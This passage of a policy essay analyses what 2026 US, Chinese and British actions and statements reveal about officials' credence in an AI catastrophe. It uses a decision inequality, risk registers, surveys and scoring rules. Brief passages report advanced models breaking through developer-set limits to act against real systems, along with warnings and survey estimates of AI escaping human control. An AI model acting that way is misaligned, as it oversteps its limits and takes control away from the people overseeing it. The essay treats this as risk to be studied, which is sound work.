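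Besides wanting to learn more, officials may dislike options with unknown probabilities, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. This could lead them to support or oppose regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI and concludes that the possible consequences would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. An official whose worst case is a rival's victory could use the same reasoning to oppose regulation.

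### Telling the explanations apart

To find out which explanation is right, an observer needs to see how the government responds when only one factor changes. The table shows how a government should behave if only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Does it take cheap measures? | Does it pay for monitoring? | Does it respond when a rival offers to cooperate? | Does it respond when costs fall? | Does it treat other catastrophes alike? |
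|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low credence | Only very cheap ones | Rarely | Rarely | Only if they fall very far | No, it acts on those it thinks likelier |
| Low valuation of the loss | Only very cheap ones | Rarely | Rarely, unless it ignores losses abroad and others will share the cost | Only if they fall very far | Yes, it neglects them too |
| High cost of acting | Yes | Yes, if bad news could change its decision | Yes, if it fears losing its lead, but not if it fears losing growth | Yes | No, it acts where protection is cheaper |
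| Low efficacy | Yes, if they work without other countries | Mainly to help verify an agreement | Yes | Rarely | No, it acts where protection works |
| Waiting to learn | Yes, if they are easy to reverse | Yes | It negotiates, but may delay the limits | Yes, it acts sooner | No, it waits only where it expects to learn |

A government that thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely and one that cares little about the loss will behave almost identically towards AI, rejecting all but the cheapest measures. Their responses to other catastrophes can help to distinguish them. If a government spends heavily on preventing pandemics that could kill as many people as AI might, indifference to mass death probably doesn't explain its inaction on AI. This comparison assumes that the government values lives equally in both cases, which is far from certain. The Environmental Protection Agency's decisions about pesticides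 implied values for a cancer case that differed nearly 600-fold. The government may also spend more on pandemics because it has vaccines and knows that they work.

New evidence that the catastrophe is likely can provide a better test, because it should win over only the government that had doubted this.

A rival's offer to cooperate doesn't help us tell whether a government thought restrictions on AI would sacrifice too much or achieve too little, because the offer changes both. If China agreed to slow down at the same time as the United States, American restrictions would remove more of the risk and sacrifice less of America's lead, so an American government that accepted could have been worried about either. A change that affected only one would be more informative. For example, a better way to detect illegal training of AI models within the country would make restrictions more effective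 without changing what a company loses by obeying them. Evidence that the restricted systems would add little to economic growth would lower the expected economic loss from restrictions without making them harder to evade.

If a government refuses a rival's offer even though it expects the rival to keep its promise, we have some evidence against both explanations. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. A government that still prefers to race when it could rely on its rival to slow down probably thinks the shared danger is small, cares little about it, or expects to gain a great deal by winning. But reliable promises may be hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh find that cooperation is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build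 a larger lead before its rival finds out. Governments have the same problem, so a refusal may show only that officials distrust the other side.

A fall in a policy's cost does little by itself to distinguish the first four explanations. Under any of them, a government should adopt a policy that has some benefit once the cost is low enough, and from the cost at which it does so we can infer only the product of credence, efficacy and loss.

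Monitoring is the best way to tell a government that is waiting to learn from one that thinks the catastrophe unlikely. In the worked example, suppose the government will learn the truth in time only if it pays 1 for monitoring. If it refuses both to act and to monitor, it can't be waiting for evidence. Waiting with monitoring would be worth 70p − 1 at credence p, so its credence must be below about 1.4%. Refusing the policy, which costs 10, showed only that its credence was at most 33%.

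That conclusion still depends on the loss of 200 and the later efficacy of 40%. If officials value the loss at less than 25, or think the policy would remove less than 5% of the probability by the time they learn the truth, they wouldn't adopt it even if they knew the catastrophe was coming, so monitoring would be worthless to them at any credence. Bostrom makes a similar point about safety tests, whose value depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government that thinks it can't restrain AI whatever the tests show has no use for them, even if it thinks the catastrophe very likely.

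## What do the words and actions of governments in 2026 show?

By early December 2026, the United States, China and Britain had all declined to impose a binding brake on frontier AI (the most capable models), but they described the danger differently. President Trump dismissed it, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival, and the British prime minister called for an international agreement to keep people in control. The implicit-odds argument, applied to their policies alone, would imply that all three governments thought a catastrophe unlikely.

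The United States provides the most evidence because its administration took several small steps between June and November. For each step, the table lists reasons other than a belief that catastrophe had become more likely.

| Step in 2026 | What else could explain it | Which explanation of inaction it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| June: order on voluntary evaluations | Voluntary tests cost little | Certainty that there is nothing to find |
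| 13 September: Trump's remarks in Ireland | AI executives had just called for a slowdown | Waiting to learn more |
| 29 September: accord with AI companies | The coming elections, and the companies' own worries | None by much |
| October: Super Intelligence Force | The elections, and recent incidents | Certainty that there is nothing to find |
| 8 November: CBS interview | The Republicans' election defeat | A belief that nobody can control the risks |
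| 19 November: agreement with Xi Jinping | China's willingness to take part | A belief that no Chinese promise is worth having |

### From June to the September remarks

In June, the administration issued an order on voluntary evaluations of AI models. Officials who were certain that the models were harmless would have little reason to test them, so the order is slight evidence that officials were not certain of this. But a company whose model looks dangerous has the most reason not to volunteer it, so officials who badly wanted to know whether the models were dangerous would probably have preferred compulsory tests.

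On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. He added that he wanted to stay ahead of China and, in the reporters' paraphrase, that winning would help address the risks.

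In a few sentences, Trump gave three explanations for not acting. If the catastrophe won't happen, p is close to 0. If losing to China would be a disaster, C is high. And if an American victory would make AI safer, a slowdown that let China win could increase the danger, so e might be negative.

Someone could oppose a slowdown for that last reason and still be very worried. Suppose an official thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely if America stays ahead and 14% likely if China takes the lead. Slowing down would make American AI safer, cutting the risk if America stays ahead to 8%, but would give China an even chance of overtaking. The overall risk would then be 11%, halfway between 8% and 14%. That is higher than 10%, so her fear of a catastrophe would lead her to oppose the slowdown. If China slowed down too and America kept its lead, the risk would be 8%, and she might support a slowdown.

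Trump's remarks don't show which of the three views decides his policy, because someone who held all three could give up any one and still oppose a slowdown. The views are also hard to reconcile, since winning can't reduce a danger that doesn't exist. He may have been thinking of different dangers, dismissing a robot takeover while worrying about what China could do with AI.

He was blunter the next day, when he phoned Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip company Nvidia, during a conference in Los Angeles and told him that robots would not take over and that the whole thing was a hoax, according to IT之家's *特朗普称AI风险可控，但不介意设置监管护栏* (2026). This is strong evidence about what he wanted people to think he believed, and reasonable evidence that he thinks a takeover is unlikely.

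Other remarks from those days are less informative about credence. Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, reported Trump's view that AI would do "more good than bad". Someone can hold that view of AI as a whole and still think it needs limits. Trump also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. If he meant that a good president could control AI without new rules, he was making a claim about efficacy, that such rules would add little.

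### The accord and the task force

Xi visited Washington later in September. Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that talks about AI guardrails at the two presidents' May meeting had ended with nothing signed. This time, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American officials were discussing with China the kind of guardrails that Trump was rejecting in public.

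On 29 September, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord at the White House. He also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding in any way, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). Another reporter asked what his intelligence officials had told him a bad actor could do with the technology, and Trump began by talking about medical discoveries.

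A promise that nobody can enforce costs a government almost nothing, so it reveals very little about credence. It may also bring a political benefit. If we call that benefit B and measure it in money, the government should act when

p × e × L + B > C.

When C is close to zero, a small B is enough, even if p is 0. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, and the Associated Press had described AI as a major issue in them. Sargent (2026) argued on a left-leaning podcast that Trump's remarks were wrecking Republicans' efforts to appear concerned about AI's future. An accord could help repair that damage whatever the president thought about the danger.

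Other things may also have mattered. The companies' own leaders had been asking for restraint since before Trump's remarks of 13 September, so he risked little opposition from the industry by endorsing some restraint. China had since agreed to the incident channel, which may have made cooperation look more useful. Trump had also heard from the executives directly and may have become more worried. An observer can't tell how much each contributed.

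In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group, which has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. The group agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". One of its leaders will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. According to a White House account, the group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

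Because it pays for monitoring, the task force fits a government that is waiting to learn better than it fits Trump's talk of a hoax. But how much it shows depends on what it costs. Just as declining to act puts a ceiling on credence, paying for something can put a floor under it. Suppose the task force and its reporting system cost $50 million, and that what officials learn will let them remove a tenth of the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If we ignore the cost of acting on the information, the monitoring is worthwhile whenever

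p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $50 million,

which is true for any credence above 1 in 200,000. Trump could think a catastrophe extremely unlikely and still consider the task force a bargain. Any political benefit would lower the floor further, and so would the task force's usefulness against ordinary hacking and biological threats, which the advisers' report will also cover.

The 120 days end around 12 February 2027. If the advisers report a serious risk of losing control of AI, the administration's response will be much better evidence of its beliefs than its decision to ask them.

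### After the midterms

The Republicans lost heavily in the November elections. In an interview broadcast by CBS on 8 November, Trump told Ross Douthat that he didn't "mind guardrails" on AI and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he worried that regulation would leave the country far behind China, in "a deep second position", and said that the Chinese had no comparable rules (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). According to a Russian translation in the state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026), he also said that AI's risks were far less real than people claimed, and that people could manage them and were already doing so.

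Saying that people are already managing the risks is different from saying that the risks are imaginary. In the decision inequality, p is the government's credence if it does nothing more. Someone may have a low p because they think the technology is harmless, or because they expect companies to control a dangerous one. New evidence that the companies' controls were failing should change the second person's mind about regulation much more than the first's. Trump's answer is also evidence that he thinks the risk can be reduced, but he could still think that a new law would add little to what companies already do.

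Trump's softer tone after the elections has an obvious political explanation, because he would now need Democratic votes in Congress to pass anything. RIA Novosti reports that Trump and other senior officials had blamed the attention to AI's dangers on a Democratic attempt to influence the midterms. If they believed this, admitting the danger would have helped their opponents more in September than in November. Sargent's account implies the opposite, that a president who wanted Republicans to win should have sounded more worried in September. An observer can't correct Trump's words for electoral motives without knowing which of these he believed.

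### What the meeting in Shenzhen tested

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It was their third meeting of the year, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

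Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the part about weapons more precisely, saying both presidents agreed that people should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is only weak evidence against the idea that American officials consider all Chinese promises worthless, since a country that already wants its own commanders in control gives up little by promising to keep them there.

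On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for people to keep the technology under control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). If Trump had refused a mutual slowdown with a rival that America trusted, his refusal would be harder to explain by fear of losing the race or doubt that the policy would work. But Xi reportedly proposed cooperation on safety, not a mutual slowdown, and Trump had reasons to doubt that cooperation would last. His administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this would strain relations.

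Bessent's remarks make it a little harder to take the fear of losing the race at face value. He said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips. If the lead in AI models is as long, a six-month pause would use up only a small part of it. But the lead in models may be much shorter, and an official worried about losing it could reasonably refuse even a brief pause. Bessent argued that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

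### Opposing readings of the American case

Commentators have drawn different conclusions from the same words. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, presented Trump as rejecting the fears and trusting the free market. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026), an NPR report drawing on his remarks of 13 September, emphasised that he was not against some guardrails. Both descriptions are fair, because Trump dismissed the predictions and also said that "we can put guardrails".

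*Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Truthdig, 2026), a left-wing critique, argues that the administration treats America's technological lead as essential to national security and can therefore describe any slowdown as dangerous. On this reading, officials may accept that AI could be catastrophic and still prioritize keeping the lead. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) observes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

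The simplest explanation is that Trump thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, and his words support it. The alternative, that he cares most about staying ahead, better fits his remarks about China and his government's chip restrictions, but it requires reading the word "hoax" as exaggeration or tactics. A credible Chinese offer of a mutual slowdown would help distinguish these explanations, since Trump would have more reason to consider it if he mainly feared falling behind. He might also both doubt the risk and want to stay ahead, in which case removing only one of these obstacles to a slowdown would not be enough.

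A third group of critics doubts that the race is a good reason for anybody. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promote the idea of a race with China because it serves them. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day placed a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt America.

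If that is right, C is much smaller than officials say. But officials may sincerely believe what the companies told them, so an observer who wants to infer their credence has to use the cost they expect, even if it is wrong.

### Alarm without a brake in China and Britain

In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay whose title translates as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. It did not call for a slowdown. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

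The essay is not a government estimate, and "could" might mean almost any probability. But if Chinese leaders share its concern, it is also unlikely that they fail to act because they care little about the loss, since they would be among the dead. Low efficacy is a better explanation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If the same is true of countries and China is behind, slowing down alone would remove none of the current risk. It would then be consistent for Chinese leaders to be very worried, keep developing AI and ask America to cooperate.

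Leaders who weren't worried might do the same, because a country that is behind gains if its rival slows down. Xi was already urging cooperation before he met Trump in Shenzhen, as Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. Another appeal for cooperation would be much weaker evidence of concern than an offer to accept limits that foreign inspectors would check and that would still bind China after it caught up.

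Roytburg also describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI, which is hard for governments to withdraw because anyone can copy it. People who thought advanced models might cause human extinction should be nervous about giving them away. But they might still see little danger in releasing today's models if they expected only far more capable ones to cause the catastrophe.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In a statement that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that people must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet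 committee on AI. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

Doubts about what one country can achieve could explain this order. Suppose a British law would remove 0.5% of the probability of a catastrophe, and an international agreement would remove 20% but has only a one-in-ten chance of being reached. Pursuing the agreement would then remove an expected 2%, four times as much as the law.

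This explains why Burnham might care more about the agreement, but not why the law should wait. If he thought the catastrophe 5% likely and put Britain's loss at $10 trillion, the law alone would be worth 0.05 × 0.005 × $10 trillion, or $2.5 billion. He should want it immediately if it cost less than that, unless passing it first would make the agreement harder to get. He may fear, for example, that AI companies would leave Britain or that he would have less to offer in the negotiations. Or he may find an international appeal easier than a fight with companies at home. His warning was only days old in early December, so the absence of a law by then is very weak evidence about his sincerity.

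The American, Chinese and British positions together complicate the implicit-odds argument. If the Chinese and British warnings are sincere, governments can take the danger seriously and still decline to impose a brake. If the warnings aren't sincere, the argument may be right about those two governments, but then official statements are poor evidence of belief, and we should be equally careful with Trump's denials.

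### How far to trust the reasons officials give

Officials can give some reasons for inaction much more comfortably than others. Fear of losing to China sounds patriotic and makes critics look as if they are helping a rival, and a promise to study the problem sounds responsible. But an official would find it very hard to say that she cares little about deaths after she leaves office, or that faster growth is worth a real chance of killing voters. She may also dislike admitting that the government is too weak to enforce a restriction. Officials will therefore cite rivals and uncertainty about the risk too often, and will rarely admit to placing a low value on what could be lost. If nobody in a government mentions placing a low value on it, that is hardly any evidence that nobody does.

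How much an official's statement shows about her beliefs depends on how likely she would be to make it if she didn't believe it. Suppose officials who think a catastrophe unlikely say so publicly 90% of the time, and officials who think it likely call it unlikely 60% of the time, because they want to reassure investors or avoid demands for action. An observer who was 50% sure that an official thought a catastrophe unlikely should be only 60% sure after hearing her say so.

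Now suppose that officials lose support by warning the public. Worried officials give a warning 30% of the time, and unworried ones 5% of the time. An observer who was 50% sure that an official was worried should be about 86% sure after hearing a warning. A statement is therefore better evidence when it hurts the person who makes it. If Sargent is right that Trump's denials damaged his own party, they are somewhat more credible than if they had helped it. Burnham's warning might have hurt him more, and been better evidence of his beliefs, if he had announced a domestic bill with it.

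Negotiations give leaders another reason to hide what they believe. If Trump privately wanted both countries to slow down, he would have a reason not to tell Xi how much, because China could then demand more in return, such as access to better chips. He would have the same reason to sound unconcerned to American reporters, since Chinese officials read the news too. Xi can gain by sounding concerned if this wins China influence over the rules that other countries adopt.

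Officials may also sincerely state a belief that isn't the real reason for their decision. A minister who opposes regulation because it would hurt companies in her region may come to believe that the danger is small because that makes her position easier to defend. Her public statement would then match her credence, but new evidence about the danger might not change her vote. Members of a government may also have different credences, so a president's sincere opinion may not represent theirs. On the day Trump dismissed "things that won't happen", House Speaker Mike Johnson, a fellow Republican, told reporters that the country needed some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away".

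## How can probability and stakes be asked for separately?

When Trump dismissed a slowdown in September, he mixed a claim about probability with claims about cost and efficacy, and nobody could tell which decided his policy. An observer could learn more by asking about one factor at a time, as Manski urged economists to do with households. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) similarly argued in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* that intelligence analysts should state an event's likelihood and its consequences separately before considering them together. Otherwise, analysts may ignore a disaster because it is unlikely, or dwell on how bad it would be and overlook its likelihood.

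### Risk registers

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the country's most serious risks. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact on separate scales, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

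| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | significant |
| 5 | above 25% | catastrophic |

The pandemic entry, for example, assumes an unknown disease that gives symptoms to as much as half the population, and scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A cyber attack on water infrastructure also scores 4 for likelihood, but only 3 for impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The separate scores show that officials consider the two equally likely but the pandemic much worse, which a single combined score might have hidden.

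Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but that of malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. The same percentage therefore means a different annual chance for each type of risk. A 5% to 25% chance over five years is about 1% to 6% a year, while the same chance over two years is about 3% to 13% a year.

The bands are also too wide for many decisions. If a policy were worthwhile only above a credence of 20%, we couldn't tell from a score of 4 whether the government should adopt it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an older edition, departments first estimate a percentage and then convert it to a score, so officials may have more precise estimates than they publish. The impact scale stops at "catastrophic", so a pandemic and human extinction would get the same score. Even a precise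 count of deaths wouldn't show how much a government would give up to prevent them.

The register gives AI no score of its own on either scale. It covers acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response, and the government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* traces this separation to an outside review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. Chronic risks are covered in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Its methodology section explains that probabilistic assessments work less well for systemic, long-lasting risks. Its entry on AI covers bias, fraud, lost jobs, cyber attacks and the design of bioweapons, but gives no likelihood or impact score and does not discuss AI escaping human control.

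In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Jarvis (2026) replied by pointing to the chronic risks document and saying that a separate AI risk register at the technology department did include such scenarios. He gave no probability. Narayan (2026), a technology minister, also gave none when he wrote in March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that many experts take the possibility seriously. AI's absence from the main register therefore doesn't imply that British officials think a catastrophe is unlikely, because they have put it in a category of risks that don't get a number.

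### Words for probabilities

British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists seven terms.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
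| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because they think a figure such as 55% would sound too precise for evidence that is mostly not numerical. They rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning and how fast the situation is changing. An analyst can call an event unlikely but say she has low confidence in that judgement, which warns the minister that her assessment may soon change.

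The scale works only if readers know it. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned probabilities to common phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility". Even official usage can confuse people. The guide to the risk register labels a 5% to 25% likelihood "High", while Infosecurity Magazine quotes "highly unlikely" as the description of the same band.

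For catastrophes, the scale's main weakness is at the bottom, where a "remote chance" can mean 4% or one in a million. The $200 billion policy in the earlier example was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above 2%, so an official could sincerely call the catastrophe a remote chance and either support or oppose the policy.

Outside formal assessments, officials don't have to use the scale. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warning of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". "May" is compatible with all seven terms on the scale. The intelligence guidance discourages analysts from using "might" in this way, because the word implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

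### Costs and efficacy on separate lines

Regulators' impact assessments include estimates of what a policy would cost and achieve, which registers and yardsticks leave out. The figures that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published for its pesticide decisions, which Cropper and colleagues later analysed, show how the entries in an assessment match the terms of the decision inequality.

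| Line of the assessment | Symbol | What the EPA's figures gave |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a ban | p | A lifetime cancer risk, typically 1 in 100,000 for someone who applied the pesticide |
| Share of the risk removed | e | Nearly all of it, unless growers switched to something as dangerous |
| Harm if it happens | L | A cancer case, with no price attached |
| Cost of acting | C | Growers' losses in the first year after a ban |

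Cropper and colleagues had to infer a price for the harm from the decisions, because only the harm had none. An agency's assessment records the figures it is prepared to defend in public, but a minister may base a decision on different ones.

For a proposed law on AI, the missing figure would probably be p, the probability of a catastrophe, because people disagree about it. The agency could still publish the law's cost (C), its efficacy (e) and the loss a catastrophe would cause (L), then calculate the probability at which the law's benefits would equal its cost, C / (e × L). This break-even calculation lets officials debate a law's efficacy and cost without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. But the result depends on the analyst's three figures, so a minister who disagrees with any of them will have a different break-even point.

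### Asking for the threshold

We can find a minister's threshold by asking her, "How likely would the catastrophe have to be for you to support this law?" If she reasons according to the decision inequality, her answer equals C / (e × L) with her own figures, which is the ratio of the law's cost to the benefit she would expect if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. We can't infer from it how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, so we have to ask that separately.

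Suppose two officials oppose a law that they agree would cost $200 billion. An observer asks each for a threshold, a credence and an estimate of the law's efficacy.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the catastrophe without the law | 1% | 15% |
| Threshold for supporting the law | 2% | 20% |
| Share of the probability the law would remove | 10% | 1% |
| Loss implied by these answers | $100 trillion | $100 trillion |

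The last row is the cost divided by the product of the threshold and the efficacy. For B, that is $200 billion / (0.20 × 0.01), or $100 trillion. The officials care equally about the catastrophe, but A opposes the law because A thinks the danger is small, while B opposes it because B thinks the law is nearly useless. Someone who knew only their votes and assumed A's figures for both would have concluded that B's credence was at most 2%.

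The answers also show what might change each official's mind. Evidence that the catastrophe was 3% likely would be enough to persuade A but not B, who already thinks it is 15% likely. But if the law's supporters redesigned it to remove 2% of the probability instead of 1%, at the same cost, B's threshold would fall to 10% and he would support the law.

People sometimes divide the work this way without a questionnaire. In slides published by the Bank of England, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes how President Obama's advisers disagreed in 2011 about the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Some said 30% to 40%, and others said as much as 80% to 90%. Obama concluded that it was "basically 50–50" and approved the raid, so his threshold for approving it was no higher than about 50%. An adviser who agreed with him about the odds could still have opposed the raid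 if she feared failure more than he did.

A threshold question requires people to imagine a different probability, and they may change other assumptions at the same time. An official who imagines a 20% chance of catastrophe may also imagine that China is frightened enough to cooperate, which would make the law more effective. The interviewer should therefore ask her to suppose that experts she trusts had persuaded her of the figure and that nothing else had changed, although her answer would still be about a situation she has never faced.

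### What national-security officials answered

A 2026 survey came close to asking for probability and stakes separately. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report responses collected between 30 April and 15 July from 111 American national-security practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the federal government. Respondents were asked how likely an AI catastrophe was and, separately, how much risk they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

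According to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a catastrophe meant at least 10 million deaths, and the limit applied to continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Four in ten respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that one in four gave it a double-digit probability.

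Respondents gave a much higher figure when asked about control. Their median probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. (The press release presents the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this, a different finding.) Many of them evidently thought that people could lose control of AI without millions of deaths. If an observer asks officials about "the risk from AI" without defining the event, officials who agree with each other could therefore give answers that differ several-fold.

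The survey also asked about particular restrictions. For example, 67% backed a ban on autonomous cyber operations and 96% said that only a human should decide to use nuclear weapons. These answers are good evidence that people who work in American national security can take the risk seriously and favour limits even though the government as a whole imposes few. Respondents explained this by saying that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign that people were losing control of AI.

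But the 61% figure doesn't show that most respondents would vote for a law to slow AI down. Someone may find the present risk unacceptable and still doubt that any available law would reduce it, and a limit on acceptable risk doesn't measure that doubt. The sample isn't typical of officials either, since more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

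No comparable survey of sitting members of Congress appears to exist. Questioning officials in large numbers would be practical, since the firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff about how they use AI, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). As a substitute for a survey of Congress, the LessWrong post *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to research every member's public statements and another to score how worried each member was about existential risk. The scores measure what politicians choose to say in public, so they also reflect politicians' motives for saying it.

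Separate questions can be informative even if respondents aren't asked for a probability of catastrophe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but in 2023, 84% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans thought the government should regulate it. This difference seems to come more from their views of regulation, which affect C and e, than from their expectations about AI. Someone who saw only the support for regulation might have guessed that Republicans were less worried about what AI would do.

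### Promising to act on a sign

A government can publicly answer a version of the threshold question by promising to adopt a measure if a stated sign appears. It might promise to require licenses for advanced AI if a model breaks out of a test and attacks outside computers. If the promise is sincere, the government expects its credence to be above its threshold after seeing the sign, though its present credence may be far lower.

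Suppose an official would support the measure if her credence in a catastrophe were above 2%. She thinks the sign has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. Seeing the sign would raise her credence from 1% to about 34%, or from 0.1% to about 5%. She could therefore sincerely promise to act on the sign at any current credence above about 0.04%. The promise shows that she would treat the sign as strong evidence and that she thinks the measure is worth having if the danger is real. A government that believed no law could work would have no reason to make such a promise.

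A promise made in advance also makes later inaction much easier to interpret. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents in July and August 2026 in which advanced models broke through the limits their developers had set and acted against real systems. Afterwards, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. If the administration had promised in June to license AI after an incident of this kind, its response would have shown whether it kept the promise. Without such a promise, officials could say they had always expected these incidents, or that the incidents were not serious enough to require licensing.

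Promises fail when the sign is vague, because a government that doesn't want to act can deny that the sign has appeared. A cynical government could also choose a sign it never expects to see, or one that would come too late for the measure to help. A company that knows reporting an incident will bring in a law it dislikes has a reason not to report it, so somebody else has to be able to detect the sign.

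### Rewarding accurate probabilities

An official who names a probability may not have thought hard about it. A scoring rule gives her a reason to by rewarding accuracy, but the obvious rules don't give her a reason to report her true probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks it 60% likely that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will stay in power for the rest of the year. If she earns a point for a correct prediction, she should predict that he will stay, for an expected score of 0.6. Suppose she instead earns whatever probability she gave to the actual outcome. Reporting 60% then has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but she can still get 0.6 by claiming to be certain that he will stay.

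A quadratic rule solves this by punishing large errors much more than small ones. Let r be the probability she states. Her score is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her expected score works out as

1 − p × (1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on what the analyst states, and it is zero when r equals p. She expects 0.76 if she states 60%, 0.75 if she states 50%, and 0.60 if she claims certainty.

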